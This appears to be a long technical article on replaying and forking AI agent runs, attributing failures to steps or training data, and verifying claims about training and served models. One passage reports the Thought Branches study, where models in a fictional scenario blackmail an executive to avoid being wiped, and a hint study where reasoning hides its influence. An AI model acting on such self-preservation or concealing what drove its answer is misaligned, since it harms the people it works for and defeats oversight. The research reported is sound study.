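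An operator can also fork a run by copying its log up to a chosen event and continuing live from there under different settings. If she changes something at step 150 of a 200-step run, she pays only for the model calls from step 150 onwards. The fork keeps the original event numbers up to the branching point, so anyone can confirm that the two runs share a history, and ActiveGraph can list how their results differ. A single fork doesn't show whether the new settings or chance caused the difference. Nakajima reports no test of whether forking helps people build better agents. ActiveGraph has no snapshots yet, so it has to replay a log of a million events from the beginning.

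Restarting everything after step 150 may repeat work that the change doesn't affect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests rerunning only the steps that depend on the changed one. This requires a record of which steps depended on which, and if a dependency is missing from the record, the new run would keep an outdated result. The new event should refer to the event it replaces, which stays in the log as evidence.

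A fork needs a more complete reconstruction than a full replay, since its live steps may use state that nobody compared. For example, Liu and Lu reconstructed one AppWorld run in two ways, and both versions passed every check. In the first, the agent's current login token happened to be identical to an earlier one, while in the second the two tokens differed. They then ran the same extra program in both versions. It logged out and tried to use the earlier token to add an entry to a playlist. The first version rejected the request because logging out had cancelled that token, but the second added the entry.

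### Questions that the record cannot answer

Once the model runs live, it may try to look up something that wasn't looked up in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes live reruns, in which the agent calls real tools again, from controlled replays, in which the experimenter freezes the tools' data. The model runs live in both, so a controlled replay is a rerun with frozen tools. An engineer can compare the two to find the source of variation. If the agent's decisions vary in live reruns but not in controlled replays, the data probably changed.

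An agent given the same case again often makes different tool calls, even when its decision stays the same. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic finance cases, with tools that returned fixed data. On average, 94 to 95 per cent of a case's runs gave its most common decision, and 67 to 69 per cent called its most common sequence of tools. When the inputs to the tools also had to match, agreement fell to between 45 and 52 per cent, on a scale where three completely different runs would score 33 per cent.

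Some of these measures depend on the number of runs. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84 per cent of data-repair cases, and used the same sequence of tools in all three on 26 per cent. Full agreement becomes less likely as runs are added. If a system gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs all agree 73 per cent of the time, and eight runs only 43 per cent. An engineer who compares two agents by this measure should run both the same number of times.

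*Replayable Financial Agents* asks experimenters to decide in advance how to treat a tool call that has no recorded answer. The software can stop, return an error or call the live tool, but it shouldn't return the recorded answer to the most similar call. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, the agent called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. In one run, it worded its search for earlier repairs slightly differently and found nothing, while in the others it found a record of 50 similar cases. A restored copy of the database is a better source than recorded answers, because it can answer calls that the original run never made. If the tools can change the data, the experimenter has to reset the copy before each run.

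### Several agents at once

Suppose a second agent checks for fraud and writes its suspicions in the same customer notes that the refund agent reads. The refund may depend on which agent reaches the notes first. If each agent makes three calls, those calls can interleave in 20 ways, and separate logs for the two agents wouldn't show which order occurred.

SymTrace records the dependencies between events and the order in which they happened. It uses that order to check the replay but leaves the scheduling to the agents' own software. If the agents run in a different order the second time, the replay stops, even though the log contains every answer. Making each agent wait for its recorded turn would avoid this, but the replay software would have to control the scheduler.

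The other two systems cover less of this problem. Chronicle doesn't record tool calls that run in parallel. ActiveGraph puts all the events of one run in a single order, but Nakajima leaves open what should happen when several programs write to the same log.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Suppose the refund agent pays customers itself. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action irreversible if the agent's software cannot restore the previous state on its own. Sending an e-mail is irreversible, while a database change is reversible if the software can roll it back. In a full replay, the payment tool returns its recorded answer and no money moves. But if the developer forgot to mark the payment as a boundary, the replay would pay the customer again. Liu and Lu disconnected their replays from the network, a sensible precaution for any replay. Chawla and Koul advise pointing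 a destructive tool at a test environment when it runs live.

A recorded success can also mislead the agent in a forked run. Suppose the operator forks the run just after the payment and connects the agent to a test copy of the payment system. The agent has read "refund paid", but the test system has no such refund, so the agent may try to pay it again. According to Luan and colleagues, the live part of a replay must not depend on an outside change that the replayed part did not recreate. The operator can fork the run before the payment, restore the payment system to its state at the fork, or reset the system and safely repeat the payment there.

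A request without a recorded answer is a serious gap in a log. If the program crashes just after sending a payment request, the log doesn't show whether the payment went through. *Agent libOS* (2026) never treats a missing answer or a timeout as proof that nothing happened. Its software records each intended action before contacting an outside service. After a crash, it can safely drop an action that it never recorded or can prove it never sent. It treats the outcome of any other action as unknown until the service confirms it, for example with a receipt.

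Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five frameworks for building agents continue an interrupted run and found that no two behaved alike. CrewAI repeated finished actions, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows repeats some earlier steps, and developers are told to make them safe to repeat. LangGraph reused finished work after a planned pause but repeated it after a crash. Khan also had several processes continue one paused run at the same moment. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action, although a person had approved it only once. Adding a check that let only one process claim the approval in a shared store fixed this.

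A common protection is to send each payment with an identifying key, so that the payment service can recognise and ignore a repeat. The program should derive the key from the action's place in the log rather than the wording of the request, which an agent may change after a restore. Ding and colleagues report this problem from work by Zheng and colleagues (2026). Some systems also define compensating steps for actions that they can't roll back. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, point out that an action with no such remedy may need a check before it happens. Once a refund is paid, the operator can only ask the customer to send the money back, so the refund assistant's program should compare the amount with the order and confirm that the customer asked for a refund before it calls the payment service.

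## Finding what caused a behaviour

A faithful replay of the wrong refund shows the operator every step that led to it, but not which steps mattered. She may suspect the payment call at the end or an odd note that the agent read early on. To find out, she has to change something and see whether the refund still happens. One changed run isn't enough, because the model might have answered differently even without the change.

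### Comparing continuations

The operator replays the run from its records up to a chosen step, then lets the agent continue live from that step many times and counts the failures. She then changes one thing, repeats the procedure and compares the two counts.

Suppose a longer refund run has nine steps. At step 6 the order database returned "return requested: yes", although the customer had only asked a question. The operator replays steps 1 to 6, connects the agent to a test copy of the payment system, and runs it live from step 7. A wrong refund follows in 18 of 20 continuations. She then changes the database value to "no", leaves everything else the same, and runs 20 more continuations, of which 3 end in a wrong refund.

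The failure rate has dropped from 90 to 15 per cent. With only 20 runs in each sample, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 70 to 97 per cent before the correction and 5 to 36 per cent after it. But they don't overlap, and if the correction made no difference, a drop this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The wrong database entry therefore accounts for most of the failures from this point. The three remaining failures must have another cause, perhaps the customer's wording. Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. She would need about 200 continuations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 80 per cent.

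The operator should still run the first batch, even though she already has a recorded failure. The uncorrected agent avoids the refund in one run out of ten, so she learns little if she corrects the entry and sees no refund in a single run. She should also try an edit that ought to be irrelevant, such as a different date format. If that lowers the failure rate too, the correction may have worked for a reason unrelated to its content. With a rented model, alternating the changed and unchanged runs is safest, in case the vendor updates something halfway through.

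### Which step to blame

Often the operator has no particular correction in mind and wants to find the step that caused the behaviour. She could ask a language model to identify it from the transcript, but *Causal Agent Replay* cites a benchmark on which the best such method picked the right step only about 14 per cent of the time. The paper's program, released in June 2026, tests each step by experiment. It keeps all earlier steps as recorded, has the model make that step's decision again from the same text, and runs the agent to the end. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the earlier conversation or switch to another model from that step on.

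Deciding a step again has a side effect, because everything after that step also runs live. Suppose the agent looks up an order, decides to refund it, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. A fresh decision at step 2 leads to a refund 40 per cent of the time, and no other step makes any difference:

| Step that the model decides again | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| 1, look up the order | 40% |
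| 2, decide to refund | 40% |
| 3, call the payment tool | 100% |
| 4, write the confirmation | 100% |

Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2, but only because rerunning the agent from step 1 also makes it repeat the decision at step 2. The program therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which repeating the decision still changes the failure rate by more than chance would explain, which here is step 2. The payment call did the damage, but it only carried out a decision the agent had already made.

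The result of this rule depends somewhat on the number of continuations. If the agent cancelled one refund in 50 at step 3, a test with 20 continuations would probably miss it, while a test with several thousand would detect it and change the identified cause to step 3. The operator should look at the size of each effect as well as the program's result.

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. In one of the paper's tests of this case, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the model decides it afresh. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3. These effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, which is more than the total effect of 0.91. To divide the total between the steps, the program uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every order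 in which an experimenter could fix the steps at their recorded values. Fixing a step first raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.30, and fixing it second raises the rate from 0.30 to 1. Each step's share is the average of these increases, 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

Hosted models may not repeat an action even at temperature zero, and some no longer accept a temperature setting. The program therefore reports how often the model repeated its recorded action, and infers causes only from frequencies, with confidence intervals. A low repeat rate doesn't invalidate the comparison if the vendor serves the same model throughout. A local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, repeated its actions exactly.

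The program has passed tests only on artificial cases in which the developer had planted the cause, and its demonstrations use simulated tools. It is still unknown how well the program would find the cause of a real failure.

### Repairs and lucky reruns

Developers often test a repair by running the task again and seeing whether it succeeds. An August 2026 study by Luan and colleagues, whose SymTrace system replays runs from their records, shows that this test can be misleading. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), using the same DeepSeek model at temperature zero, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Human annotators marked the earliest step in each failed run at which someone could have corrected the error. This was hard even for people. Three annotators working independently all chose the same step in 74 per cent of cases, and a fourth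 made the final choice.

Restarting the task reproduced the same failure in 67.97 per cent of attempts, while replaying the run up to the marked step and then continuing live reproduced it in 80.78 per cent. SymTrace reproduced the recorded part exactly every time, so the remaining differences arose after it. In one case, the agents continued from identical histories but gave three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it had received too many requests.

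In 71 per cent of cases, SymTrace also had only two or three steps to reuse, and its advantage over starting again was 9.8 percentage points. When it reused at least nine steps, the advantage was 25.7 points. Finally, a language model judged whether two failures were the same, and an audit of 72 judgments confirmed five errors. In all five, the model had classed a genuine reproduction as a different failure.

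The researchers then compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after the system reviews its own answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with a second agent's critique | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step and intervene there | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step and intervene there | 1 | 3.73% |
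| Replay to a suspicious step and add advice about the symptom | 1 | 20.15% |

Critiques did no better than simply trying again, which suggests that their successes were mostly luck. The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A developer who had changed one of those systems between runs might have blamed the change for a failure that was due to chance.

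A successful rerun can also hide the original fault. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but they never obtained the weather records. With feedback, they reported that they couldn't determine the answer. In one rerun without feedback, they answered 30 per cent, said they had relied on general patterns, and passed the test.

The targeted method chose its step with fixed rules and a model that looked for symptoms such as repeated actions or ignored instructions. It did better on average than the random step, so a fresh continuation alone can't explain its result. But four in five failures remained, and the experiment used only one model and tested the choice of step and the advice together. Each case also got only one continuation. To establish that the method repaired a particular run, the developer would still have to compare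 many continuations with and without the advice.

### Sentences in a chain of thought

A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before giving its final answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested each sentence as if it were a step in an agent's run. They used ten hard mathematics problems that a small DeepSeek reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They cut each solution at every sentence and had the model continue 100 times from each cut. Then they compared the final answers when the sentence was kept with those when the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning.

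Their score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Here q(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence stays, and p(a) is the share when the model replaces it. Suppose the model gets the right answer 80 per cent of the time with the original sentence and 40 per cent with the replacement, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The score is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The score is zero if replacing the sentence doesn't change the shares.

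In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The chance of a correct final answer declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This test doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

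Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than calculations did. A calculation often follows from the plan, so a model tends to redo a missing calculation.

A model can leave an idea out of one sentence and state it in the next. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads a company's e-mails and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the system. From each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. Some included sentences that a reader would naturally take for the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four attempts,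 and removing them hardly changed what the models did (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

The result for plans partly follows from the method, since a model that never writes a plan to threaten anyone is unlikely to send a threat. The result for self-preservation is more informative, but Macar and colleagues don't claim it is conclusive, because a motive could affect the model's internal computation without appearing in its text.

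If an investigator inserts a sentence she wrote herself into a transcript and the model makes the same decision, that is weak evidence that the idea in the sentence is unimportant. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern, and these had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Correcting a tool's answer should cause less trouble, because that text normally comes from outside the model.

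A transcript can also omit something that influenced the answer. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved opening sentences from each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have biased many small choices in the reasoning. For instance, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often. An investigator who looks for a single false sentence in such a transcript may not find one.

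Resampling is expensive. An average solution in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens. The operator of the refund assistant could save money by testing only a few suspicious sentences. She also needs a vendor that shows the model's reasoning and lets her continue it from a partial text, and many vendors don't.

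### Reading what nobody recorded

Serving software normally discards a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute and pass on as it runs. The model in *Thought Anchors* has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, and each head computes how strongly each token draws on every earlier token. For a solution of 4,200 tokens, the model computes about 17 billion attention weights, which take up 34 GB at 16 bits each, compared with less than 20 kilobytes for the text.

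An investigator who has the model's weights and the exact tokens can run the text through the model again and compute any of these numbers. She doesn't need the original random draws, because the tokens are fixed. The results may differ from the original in the last digits, which seldom matters for this purpose. A customer who rents the model can't do this, but the vendor can if it kept the tokens and that version of the weights.

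Bogdan and colleagues analysed their 20 solutions in this way and found that certain attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, reconsiderations and checks. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have larger effects when resampled, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how later tokens changed. These changes were also only weakly correlated with the resampling effects (0.20). Internal measurements like these can help an investigator choose which sentences to resample, but so far they don't replace resampling.

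### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Editing the conversation will not explain a habit that the model acquired in training. Suppose the assistant tends to issue a refund whenever a customer writes "too late", and its vendor wants to know which training examples caused this. The direct test is to retrain the model without a suspected example, but repeating this for millions of examples would take far too much compute. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) use one training run to estimate the effect of every example.

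They give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its contribution to training. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. The influence of example i on an output f, such as the model's error on one test question, is the rate at which f changes with wᵢ. The predicted effect of removing a set S of examples is minus the sum of their influences:

change in f ≈ − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, for i in S

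A model with a single number θ shows how this works. θ starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards a target. The first target is 4 and the second is 8, so θ becomes 2 and then 5. If an example has weight w, it moves θ by w/2 of the distance. The second example's influence on the final θ is 3, half the distance from 2 to 8. The first example's influence is 1, because it moves θ by 2 and the next step halves that contribution. The method therefore predicts a final θ of 4 without the first example and 2 without the second, and both predictions are right. Without either example, it predicts 1, but the true value is 0. This prediction is wrong because adding the two influences ignores the interaction between the examples.

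The computation works backwards from the last training step, and at each step it needs the model's state at that point (the 2 in the example). Saving every state would take far too much storage. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recreates the others by repeating the training between them. It divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then divides each segment in the same way, beginning with the last. With k = 10, a run of 1,000 steps needs about 30 saved states at a time and four passes through the training instead of one. Training has to be deterministic, or the recreated states would differ from the originals.

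To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random samples of 1 per cent of the training data and retrained the models. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model they fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent of it.

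Studying each output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The backward computation can process a weighted combination of outputs in one pass, so *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influences on many outputs from fewer passes.

Long training runs are a bigger obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied the method to a full run of 30,518 steps, numbers grew too large for the computer to represent, and 44.7 per cent of the scores had no finite value. Capping the numbers made all the scores finite, but the scores still predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance (correlations of 0.17 and 0.22). Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99.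 *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which analyses approximate methods rather than MAGIC, also identifies run length and learning rate as main sources of error. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gives infinite or useless values unless the developer first modifies it so that small changes in the data have smooth effects. A vendor may therefore be unable to apply the method to a model it has already trained in the usual way.

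A result for one model may not apply to the next. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, their new rankings of individual blocks of text correlated at most 0.09 with the original rankings. Findings about whole types of data were more stable across runs. In a separate test, the model solved none of 200 problems after all the worked examples were removed, but solved 148 after the same amount of data was removed at random. So the vendor might learn that one document contributed to this assistant's refund habit, remove it, train a new model, and find that the new model had learned the same habit from other documents.

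### Three faults and one complaint

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the decline to three separate faults in the infrastructure that serves the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system select lower-quality output too often. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the routing fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

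The cause was hard to find partly because Claude's answers differ from one attempt to the next anyway. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the faults at first looked like normal variation in performance. Their impact was also small at first. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's status page, which dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August, and another from 26 August to 5 September. An engineer can easily miss a fault that affects few requests, even after repeating a prompt many times.

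Because the faults overlapped and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, different users reported different symptoms, and no single cause was clear from the reports. Anthropic said its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The fault in token selection was especially hard to diagnose because it came and went with unrelated changes, such as whether debugging tools were on.

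Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the requests that had gone wrong, which made the failures hard to reproduce. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that engineers had identified the root causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

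A vendor can narrow such a search without reading anyone's messages if it logs which server, hardware and software version handled each request. Suppose 1 per cent of requests go to a misconfigured group of servers, and 30 per cent of complaints come from those requests. Counting complaints by server would reveal that group. If one affected user agreed to share a conversation, engineers could run the same tokens on each kind of server and compare the probabilities, as in the tests for batch invariance.

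## Checking another party's claim about a run

Anthropic's customers could see that answers had got worse, but they had to rely on the company's explanation of the cause. Outsiders also have to trust a developer's claim about which data produced a model, or a vendor's claim about which model wrote an answer. The developer may want to hide data it wasn't allowed to use, and the vendor can save money by serving a cheaper model.

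Hatta points out that someone who gets only the weights, only the code or only the data can't check whether the disclosed procedure produced the weights. The Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires the code and the weights, but only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, so a model can meet the definition even if nobody outside can verify where it came from.

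### Repeating parts of a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a developer to show that she did the work of training a model. She might need this if someone stole the model and claimed it as their own, or if a client had paid her to train it. During training she saves the weights every k steps, together with the settings, a list of the examples used in each step and a hash of those examples. A verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the next saved set. Rounding differs between machines, so he accepts the result if the distance between the two sets is below a tolerance δ.

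Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as training, so the verifier repeats only the Q largest changes between saved weights in each pass through the data. If a run has 10 passes of 1,000 steps, with weights saved every 50 steps and Q = 2, the verifier repeats 10 × 2 × 50 = 1,000 of the 10,000 steps. The largest changes are chosen because genuine training steps usually change the weights only slightly, while a thief who invents a history for stolen weights has to include a large change at some point to reach them. The verifier also tests whether the starting weights look like random draws of the declared kind. Otherwise the thief could train the stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start.

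Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record takes at least as much work as training. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported a forgery that took less work than training and used artificial training examples. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier could block this forgery by checking shorter intervals, but they also built others that took less work than training and succeeded under many settings. A forger can exploit the rule for choosing which steps to check, or hide false steps within the tolerance, which nobody can set tightly without a better understanding of the noise in training. Fang and colleagues, who include several of the method's inventors, conclude that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory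 of how neural networks train. A record that passes is therefore weak evidence that the training happened as claimed if the other party might be a determined forger.

### Testing whether a model has seen the data

A regulator usually cares more about which data a developer used than about how much work she did. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, have the developer hand over the data in order, the code and the saved weights. Their main test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on. For an example d and weights W, they define memorisation as

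M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Suppose the average held-out loss stays at 3.0 while the loss on a training example d falls from 3.1 to 2.8 during the segment of training that is supposed to contain d. Memorisation, which is the held-out average minus the loss on d, then rises from −0.1 to 0.2. Memorisation usually peaks at the end of that segment and then fades, but invented weights lack this peak. The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, trained for 18,000 steps with the weights saved every 1,000. Testing 1 per cent of the examples was enough to reveal invented weights, and the new tests added about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for the run.

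The same measure shows whether the developer skipped data she claims to have used. The verifier finds the rise in memorisation below which a tenth of the held-out examples fall, then calculates the share of declared examples that also fall below it. If the developer trained on all the declared examples, that share is perhaps 1 per cent. If she skipped half, the skipped ones behave like held-out examples, so the share becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per cent. Dividing this by 10 per cent gives 0.55, which is an upper limit on the fraction skipped because the 5.5 per cent includes some examples she did train on.

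Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset to prevent a developer from designing data to fit weights she already has. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, so changing one character of one example changes both. The developer therefore has to finalize the data before she can know the weights at any point in training.

The memorisation test can't detect additional data, because the verifier has no copy of the undeclared examples to test. He has to retrain whole segments and check whether the resulting weights differ too much from the saved ones. If the developer added data to half of the 18 segments, retraining three at random has about a 90 per cent chance of including an affected one. If she added it to only one, the chance is one in six. A large addition also makes the weights change more than usual, which helps the verifier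 choose which segments to retrain. Choi and colleagues accept that a modest addition in a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't rule out a backdoor or a copyright violation. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or to a system that learns online from its users, since the data doesn't exist when the seed has to be fixed.

### Two trainers and a referee

If every machine that runs a job correctly produces the same bits, the verifier doesn't need to allow for small numerical differences. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses this to settle disputes. Most of the team works at Gensyn, which later released Open-1B. In *Verde*, a client gives the same job to two training companies. If they return the same weights, she accepts them. If not, at least one company is wrong, and a referee has to find out which. The referee may be the client herself, who lacks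 the resources to train the model.

The two companies agree on the initial state and disagree on the final one, so at some step they must start from the same state and finish in different ones. An older scheme by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum finds that step by binary search. Suppose the run has 80,957 steps, as Open-1B's did, and one company made an error in step 30,000. The referee asks both for a hash of their state after step 40,478. The hashes differ, so she looks at the first half. The hashes after step 20,239 match, so the error came later. Each comparison halves the remaining interval, and 17 are enough to reach a single step because 2¹⁷ is 131,072, which is more than 80,957.

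Verde reaches the same result in fewer rounds because hashes are short enough for each company to send many at once. With 20 evenly spaced hashes per round, four rounds are enough for this run. Between rounds, the companies retrain the disputed stretch to produce more closely spaced hashes, repeating less than 6 per cent of the original training in total. With 100 hashes per round, they need three rounds and repeat about 1 per cent, but they must store more snapshots.

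Even one step may be too much for the referee to repeat. She therefore asks each company for a list of hashes covering every operation in the step, including its inputs and outputs, and looks for the first entry that differs. There are three possibilities:

- The companies performed different operations. The referee compares them with the model that the client specified.
- They used different inputs. The referee traces the input back to the agreed starting state or to an earlier operation on which they agreed, and sees which company changed it.
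- They performed the same operation on the same inputs and got different outputs. The referee recomputes that one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.

The last case takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A company also can't change its claim partway through, because the list of operations has to hash to the value the company gave for the whole step.

The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest, and she doesn't need to know which. If both are dishonest, the referee can accept a wrong result, and two companies that rent the same data centre may share a fault. The client also pays for two runs on slower, reproducible software. In Arun and colleagues' tests, this software added 67 per cent to the training time of a model with a billion weights on a single A100 GPU. A cryptographic proof would need only one company, but producing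 the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job.

An auditor of Open-1B doesn't need to hire a second company, because she can compare any step with its published hash.

### Checking which model wrote an answer

Suppose the shop's vendor promises to run a particular open model but stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and makes the answers slightly worse. The operator has the published weights, but even an honest vendor's text may differ from what her own copy generates because of rounding.

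*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the vendor's text with a trusted copy's choices token by token. The verifier gives her copy the vendor's whole text at once, which is several times faster than generating it. At each position she works out which token her copy would have chosen after the vendor's preceding text, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

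This requires the vendor's random seed. Most servers choose a token by adding a random number to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier adds the same random numbers. The score for each token is

score = (highest total) − (total of the vendor's token)

Suppose that, at temperature 1, the verifier's copy gives "refund" a logit of 5.00 and "reply" 4.90, and the random numbers added to them are 0.30 and 0.41. The totals are 5.30 and 5.31, so her copy picks "reply". If the vendor's text has "refund" there, the score is the difference between the totals, 0.01. Rounding could easily explain a score that small, but not the 4.11 that a token with a total of 1.20 would get. The method caps very large scores and averages over many tokens.

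To set the threshold, the verifier runs the promised model honestly on every kind of hardware and software she considers acceptable. She then picks a value that the average score of an honest batch rarely exceeds. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for at most 1 per cent false alarms. They report how well the scores separate honest from altered batches at that level, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rather than a miss rate. For 4-bit weights, the figure was above 0.999 with 300 tokens.

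Smaller changes take more text to detect. A slightly altered setup often produces over 95 per cent of the same tokens as the honest one, so most of the text contains no evidence. With two models of 8 billion weights each, the researchers needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a large change such as 4-bit weights, and 1,000 to 5,000 when the server stored only its cached data in 8 bits. With a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a threshold that allowed for different types of GPU, the averaged score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that picked at random between the two most probable tokens 1 per cent of the time. Both changes became detectable when the researchers used the same hardware as the vendor or gave more weight to rare large scores.

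An operator without the seed can use her own copy of the model to measure how probable the vendor's tokens are. For some changes, this takes 5 to 10 times as much text as a test that uses the seed, and a dishonest vendor can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right. If the vendor accepts a temperature of zero, she doesn't need a seed, and researchers have checked several commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way. A customer of a closed model can't use any of these tests unless someone with access to the weights runs them for her.

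### Fingerprints of the computation

Verifiers can work with much shorter texts if the vendor also sends a fingerprint of the model's activations, because a different model or setup can produce the same tokens with slightly different activations. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer, encoded in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the text through her own copy of the model and compares its activations with the fingerprint. The paper reports that the method detected changes to the model, prompt or number format with 100 per cent accuracy and no false alarms.

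Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC applies one threshold to all models and fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits). Their fingerprint combines the activations into a few numbers, using random weights that both sides know. They fit the threshold to each setup. The method detected 4-bit model weights from 2 tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than existing methods for the same accuracy. The two papers may disagree partly because they tested different changes, and Karvonen and colleagues were assessing a rival to their own method.

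A fingerprint shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A vendor could write "your refund is on its way" himself, run the right model over it and send a genuine fingerprint. This would not reduce his computing costs, so fingerprints are better suited to catching vendors who try to save on computing than vendors who want to control the answer.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose training relied on answers generated on strangers' computers. Validators used TOPLOC to check the answers up to 100 times faster than they were generated. They could reduce the work further by checking only random batches, because the computers' owners didn't know which batches would be checked and would lose their reward if caught cheating. If a validator checks one batch in ten and recognises every bad one, the chance of escaping detection is 90 per cent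 for someone who cheats on one batch and 0.5 per cent for someone who cheats on 50.

### Tolerance and exact equality

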